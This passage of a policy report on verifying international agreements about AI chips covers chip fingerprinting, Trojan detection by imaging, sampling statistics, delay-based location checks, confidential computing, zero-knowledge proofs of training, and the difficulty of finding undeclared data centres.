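Every chip tested was on the register. A cheat would more likely substitute an unregistered chip, and the closest match would still be a registered one. The inspector would therefore need a limit on how far a genuine chip's result may differ from its registered fingerprint, but Tee and Happel found that results from the same chip occasionally vary a lot. They have not tested whether the fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes or years of use, or whether someone could simulate a chip.

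They also want to use a chip's response time to limit how far it could be from the inspector. This is hard because a run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the program run 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel more than 4,000 km and back.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each part of a graphics processor took to reach memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, which is some evidence that it is stable. They could also distinguish that processor from another without error, but the two were different products with different numbers of processing units. They acknowledge that this does not show the method can separate two chips of the same model.

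Such fingerprints reveal which chip produced them and contain no information about the owner's data or programs. Identifying the chip is the purpose here, but it would be a privacy problem if a website identified its visitors' devices this way.

### Comparing a chip with its design

A fingerprint can show that a chip is the same as before, but not that it was free of hardware Trojans when the inspector registered it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues looked for Trojans directly by comparing manufactured chips with their design files. They assumed that the design was trustworthy and that someone had changed it at the factory or in transit.

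They had four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometers. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they could not alter the finished chips, so one team secretly altered the design files instead. It made ten changes per chip, each to a single logic cell, the small building block that carries out one operation. A second team ground and etched away the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope and had a program compare every cell with others of its type. Puschner and colleagues report these results:

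| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for people to check by eye. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, which had only six replaced cells, so the true detection rate there could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent.

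In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same pictures with a better method and found every change. But they found that some cells with different functions look the same, or almost the same, most commonly on the 28 nm chip. The first team had chosen its changes at random, but a real adversary could choose cells that are hard to tell apart, so the detection rates are weak evidence of soundness. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid cells that look alike.

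Current AI processors are far larger than the areas in this test, which measured 1 to 2 square millimeters, and their features are much smaller than 28 nanometers. At the speed achieved for the 28-nanometer chip, one microscope would need more than three years to image an 800-square-millimeter processor.

This is template matching without secrecy. The design file is the reference, and the inspector needs all of it, although it may be the manufacturer's most valuable secret. The examination also destroys the chip, so the inspector can examine only a sample. If someone changed the design before production, every chip has the same flaw and examining one may be enough. If only some chips are bad, a small sample can miss them. For example, if 10 chips in a batch of 100 contain a Trojan, an inspector who examines five will pick only good ones 58 percent of the time.

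### Trust, leaks and lasting results

The methods differ most in what they reveal and in how long their results remain valid:

| Method | What it measures | What the verifier has to trust | What leaks | After the inspector leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual proof | Responses of a prepared object | Nobody can imitate the object | Little, since the verifier supplied the object | Works until the list runs out |
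| Room check | Radio reflections in a room | Nobody can imitate the room or has seen the list | Information about the layout, of unknown extent | Works until the host can predict the responses |
| Radio enclosure | Radio reflections in a case | The monitor inside the case | Only an alarm | Works while the power stays on |
| Protective foil | Electrical properties of the foil | The foil and the circuit that reads it | Little | Works even after the power has been off |
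| Chip fingerprint | A race between parts of a chip | Nobody can simulate the chip or speed up the race | The chip's identity | Untested over long periods |
| Chip imaging | The layout of logic cells | The design file, and that the sample is typical | The whole design | Other chips need seals or guards |

An inspector could combine some of them, for example by fingerprinting a batch of chips, destroying a random sample to look for Trojans, and later checking that the chips in use come from the same batch. The fingerprint would then partly replace seals and guards. It would not show whether someone had since attached other hardware to the chip, so the inspector would still need an enclosure for that. Designers of verification systems for AI hardware are cautious about such tools. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, for instance, does not rely on PUFs or tamper-evident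 seals as the only defense against counterfeits and tampering.

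## Proposals for verifying claims about AI hardware

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it often cannot tell where a chip goes after the first sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In November 2026 Congress was negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act would require some form of check, such as inspections, company reports or location signals, on whether exported chips have reached a forbidden destination. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker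 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

Other proposals concern treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI projects unless they can check that their rivals do the same. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that such tools would let both countries set that pace without naively trusting each other.

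### Five claims about AI chips

Warhead comparison depends on three conditions. Both sides accept a reference item as genuine, the measurement responds to the property in question, and that property does not change between inspections. Claims about AI chips meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Claim | Trusted reference | Measurement tied to the claim | Does the property stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
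| A chip matches an approved design | A batch that both sides have examined | Images of the circuits | Yes |
| A site holds the declared number of chips | Only a way to recognize a chip | A count, or roughly the power use | Only while seals or cameras prevent changes |
| Chips are where their owner says they are | Servers at known places | Signal delay | No, someone can move a chip in hours |
| Chips run only permitted work | None | None that works in every case | No, a new program loads in seconds |
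| No undeclared site exists | None | Indirect signs, such as cooling equipment | No, someone may build one later |

### Comparing chips with a reference batch

Checking a claim about a chip's design most closely resembles comparing warheads, but it is easier. The two sides can watch the factory make the reference batch, whereas with warheads they have to find a reference that nobody could have faked. They can also destroy some of the chips in testing.

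Suppose a data center has 10,000 accelerators (chips specialized for AI), and the host claims that all of them match a reference batch. The inspector wants to be 95 percent sure of noticing if the host has substituted 5 percent of them, perhaps with chips that have an extra circuit for hiding forbidden work. An inspection could go as follows:

1. The two sides pick the reference batch at random from the factory's output and keep it under both their seals.
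2. The host gives the inspector a list of the serial numbers and positions of all 10,000 chips.
3. The inspector picks n chips at random, and the host removes them while she watches.
4. The two sides compare the circuits of these chips with those of the reference batch.
5. The inspector accepts the claim if every chip matches.

The probability that n randomly chosen chips include no substitute is about 0.95^n. The inspector wants this to be 5 percent at most:

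```
0.95^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4
```

She therefore has to examine 59 chips. The number hardly depends on the size of the data center. It would be 57 for 1,000 chips, and it falls much further only for small groups, to 45 for 100 chips. But it depends strongly on how many chips the host has substituted. For very large data centers, the numbers are:

| Share of substituted chips | Chips to examine | Chips to examine if the comparison misses half of the substitutes |
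|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The last column is relevant because the first imaging test in the previous section missed three of the six replaced cells on its most modern chip.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a much smaller sample, about one in a thousand finished devices. In the example, that means testing ten chips, which would detect the 5 percent substitution only 40 percent of the time. They calculate that this rate would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. (Their note describes the formula as the chance that no compromised device is sampled, but it gives the chance that at least one is.) Sampling is of little use when a single compromised chip is enough, as it may be for someone trying to copy a powerful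 model out of a protected system. At one in a thousand, that chip would escape examination 99.9 percent of the time.

Only step 4 still lacks a zero-knowledge method. Preloads and secret foils let an inspector compare two warheads without seeing either, but nobody has an equivalent for a chip's circuits. The electron microscope described in the previous section shows the inspector the whole design, and at the speed estimated there, imaging 59 large processors would take about 180 years. The inspector would have to examine small areas chosen at random and might miss a local change.

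Chip fingerprints don't solve this problem, because they identify an individual chip but not its design. The two sides could use an information barrier, a sealed computer that compares the images and reports only whether they match, but they would have to agree on who builds it and who examines it last.

### Counting and locating chips

An inspector can confirm that a site holds at least 10,000 chips by looking at them. Showing that the host has no more than that is much harder, because the inspector has to rule out every place where the host could keep others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) finds the same asymmetry throughout verification, where a state can easily show that it has something but can hardly prove that it doesn't.

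A site's power use provides a rough check on how many chips it has. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. Another 500 chips at full speed would add half a megawatt, but the host could hide them by running every chip at about 5 percent less power.

A count is also out of date as soon as someone moves a chip. The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act allows "periodic" audits as one way to comply. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can move incriminating chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for the same reason.

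To check a chip's location from a distance, a server can time its answers:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server measures the time t between question and answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light.
4. Other servers do the same, and the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

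If a chip answers a server's query within 1 millisecond, it is within 150 km of the server, or within about 100 km if the signal went through optical fiber, where light is a third slower. Unexplained network delays enlarge the area where the chip could be. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish neighboring data centers.

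A cheat can delay a chip's answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't send the answer before the question arrives. To make a chip in a forbidden country seem close, he would have to extract its key and put a copy in a machine near the server. The check therefore relies on the chip's maker to protect the key.

The method reveals how far a chip is from the server, although the claim being verified is only that the chip is in a permitted region. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to object to this if they consider their chips a crucial part of their military power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that the timing signals don't disclose a chip's models or data.

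In principle, a host could hide the chip's distance the way a preload hides a neutron count. Suppose the limit is 1,000 km, which corresponds to a 10-millisecond round trip in fiber. The host delays the answer by 9 milliseconds if the chip is 100 km away and by 1 millisecond if it is 900 km away. The server measures 10 milliseconds either way, while a chip beyond the limit still can't answer in time. Variations in network delay might still hint at the distance, as noise does with an imperfect preload.

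Location checks are the most developed proposal for AI chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged in 2024 that a software-only version was feasible and relatively cheap. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have since demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Tavenner reports that CSET researchers compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and signal timing were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them.

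On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement. The tool relies on signed reports from the chips, and according to Voltgrid News, only the two newest generations can produce them.

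Even a chip's exact location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### Permitted and forbidden computations

Suppose a treaty allows a company to train a model on ordinary biology papers but not on a collection of dangerous ones. If the model and the amount of text are the same, the permitted and prohibited training runs perform the same matrix multiplications in the same order, but on different numbers. The chips draw almost the same power and exchange the same amount of data, and the company would normally encrypt the numbers before they leave the building. An inspector therefore lacks a measurement comparable to a warhead's neutron count, which depends on what the warhead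 is made of.

Some kinds of work can be told apart from the outside. Training one large model on many chips requires much more communication between them than answering users' questions does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would therefore let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips. But this distinction is becoming less clear, because in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers, and producing them takes much of the computing time. Harack and colleagues note that workloads are hard to classify reliably even with detailed usage data and nobody hiding anything.

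The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the owner to turn the chips off if inspectors can't get enough assurance. Inspectors or approved equipment then confirm that the chips stay off, which can be checked with a power meter, without verifying what the chips compute.

### Checking the records of a computation

Harack and colleagues, whose report Oxford University led, want to verify records of the work instead of its physical effects:

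1. While the chips are running, trusted equipment makes commitments to the code, data and models they use.
2. The host later sends the originals to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together.
3. This data center checks the originals against the commitments and tests whether they comply with the rules. The inspector can keep some of the tests secret.
4. Only the results leave the neutral data center.

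In one version, the AI chips make the commitments themselves using *confidential computing*, a feature of some leading chips that protects data during processing and can sign statements about it. In the other, new network equipment commits to all the traffic. Harack and colleagues estimate that devices outside the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. The neutral data center serves as the trusted referee in the proofs of Fisch and colleagues. In practice it is a building-sized information barrier, and both sides would have to examine everything in it.

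Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization RAND, divide verification into six layers. A full version of each could in theory detect violations alone:

- security features inside the AI chips
- taps that record the data exchanged between chips
- analog sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
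- national intelligence

Several layers of verification help most if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each independently miss a violation 30 percent of the time, all three miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. If one dishonest supplier could disable all three, they might all miss it 30 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues say that the layers involving people could provide some assurance fairly soon, but that states will probably be able to circumvent the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

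One of these problems is the design of the network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all traffic where a data center connects to the outside world, so that the two sides don't have to trust the processors in every server. The fingerprints are evidence for later checks and don't show by themselves whether the work was legal. Someone could carry data past the tap on a disk, so the building would also need guards or searches.

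Using power sensors, an inspector could compare the computing time that the declared work requires with what the chips could have done at the measured power. The inspector would also need to know how efficiently the chips can work, which is difficult. If a host declares that its programs use 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed when they actually use 50 percent, the declared work takes a fifth less time than the inspector believes, and the host can use that time for undeclared work.

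Aarne and Petrie discuss *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, which would put a small "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip. The processor would confirm what the chip has done and could also prevent it from breaking the rules. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

Two rival blocs might not trust any single guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build one to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly approve forbidden work by rigging its own processor. But a bloc could still rig its processor to give a wrong output at a chosen time, shutting down its rival's chips. The part that compares the outputs also needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps a set of nested enclosures, each made by a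 different bloc.

| Mechanism | What the inspector learns | What the two sides have to trust | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Approximate distance from each server | The key in the chip, and the servers | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Confidential computing | Commitments and test results | The chip's maker and the neutral data center | Features on sale, neutral data center only proposed |
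| Network taps | Commitments and test results | The taps, and that no data bypasses them | Proposed designs |
| Power sensors | Power use, which may show how busy a site is | The sensors, and the estimate of efficiency | Analysis methods still an open problem |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Whether the chip followed the rules | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | Commercial security parts exist, but an internationally trusted design was only a proposal in 2025 |

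### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference and training

A digital zero-knowledge proof could replace the neutral data center for some claims. Take *inference*, the use of a finished model. The host publishes a commitment C to its model W. For an input x and an output y, it then proves the following statement without revealing W:

```
There is a model W with commitment C such that f(W, x) = y
```

Here f is the agreed sequence of calculations. A proof of training similarly shows that an agreed number of training steps on committed data turns one committed model into another. Either proof can therefore expose a host that misreports a computation it has committed to.

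The verifier can check a computation at random with far less work than repeating it. Suppose the host claims that multiplying two n × n matrices A and B gives the matrix M. The usual method takes n³ multiplications, but the verifier can pick a random list of n numbers, r, and check that A(Br) = Mr, which takes only 3n². For n = 10,000, this is more than 3,000 times less work. If each number in r is one of p possible values, a wrong M passes with probability at most 1/p. The arithmetic must be exact, so the host first rounds the model's values to whole-number codes. To keep the matrices secret, the host commits to them and proves that similar checks succeed on the committed numbers.

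The cryptography requires a great deal of computation from the host. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. A single modern AI chip can calculate such a pass in less than a second, so the proof took on the order of a thousand times as long. Proving training takes even longer. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, also from 2024, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove each training step for a network with only 10 million parameters, though the verifier's part took only 130 milliseconds. At 15 minutes per step, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove, and leading models have thousands of times as many parameters. Proving has probably become faster since then, but it would have to become enormously faster before a company could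 prove the training of a leading model.

Rerunning only part of the work takes much less computation. Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 segments, each with a committed start and end point, and the host has falsified 1 percent of them. According to the table above, rerunning 299 randomly chosen segments, about 3 percent of the work, has a 95 percent chance of exposing the host. But someone has to run these segments on a computer that both sides trust with the data. Baker and colleagues also warn that a host could design its code and data to defeat such partial checks.

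Neither method can show that the host used no other chips. A zero-knowledge proof of a computation is equally valid whether the host ran it in the inspected building or in another country a year earlier. A host with 10,000 declared chips could honestly prove every declared computation while doing forbidden work on 2,000 chips elsewhere. To rule this out, the inspector has to verify physical facts, namely how many chips exist and where they are.

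### Sites that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small an undeclared data center can be before it becomes hard to find. They measure size in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same computing power:

| H100-equivalents | Power use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
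| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits into a 12-meter container |

One program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. These figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of this range would be difficult to conceal.

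Sales records help limit how much a state can hide. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

Some treaty proposals would require inspectors to find much smaller sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold for monitoring at 16 H100s, which fit into two servers. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but they have no reliable way to find 16 chips bought before the treaty.

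### The case for and against borrowing from nuclear verification

Computer chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because, like plutonium, they are physical and only a few facilities can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, produces nearly all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium.

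The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines such accounts with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers each of the agency's tools as a possible model for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections of data centers as possible today, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues add that the IAEA increasingly uses cameras around the clock, and that US meat producers may slaughter animals only when a government inspector is on site.

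Nuclear history also shows that a good measurement can make an agreement possible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons, because their warheads were arranged differently.

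Fujimoto and Benz use the same example to explain that experts can independently check a neutron measurement against an objective standard, but have no comparable measurement that reveals whether an AI system will cause harm. They also list three differences between AI and nuclear weapons identified by the former diplomat Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital and doesn't need the same large infrastructure. It also changes so quickly that a treaty may be out of date before negotiators finish it.

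There are well over a thousand times as many leading AI chips as US and Russian warheads. Warhead designs stay in service for decades, but chipmakers release new designs every year or two, and each would need its own reference batch. Having a hidden warhead is itself a violation of the agreement, whereas most AI chips are used legally most of the time. Harack and colleagues add that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never accepted significant limits on an important military technology that had no substitute.

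Physics sets the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, so a limit on plutonium can stay the same for decades, but the computing power needed for a dangerous AI system falls as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty would have to lower its computing threshold over time to keep covering the same capabilities, and that as the threshold falls, finding hidden sites is likely to be the first part of verification to fail.
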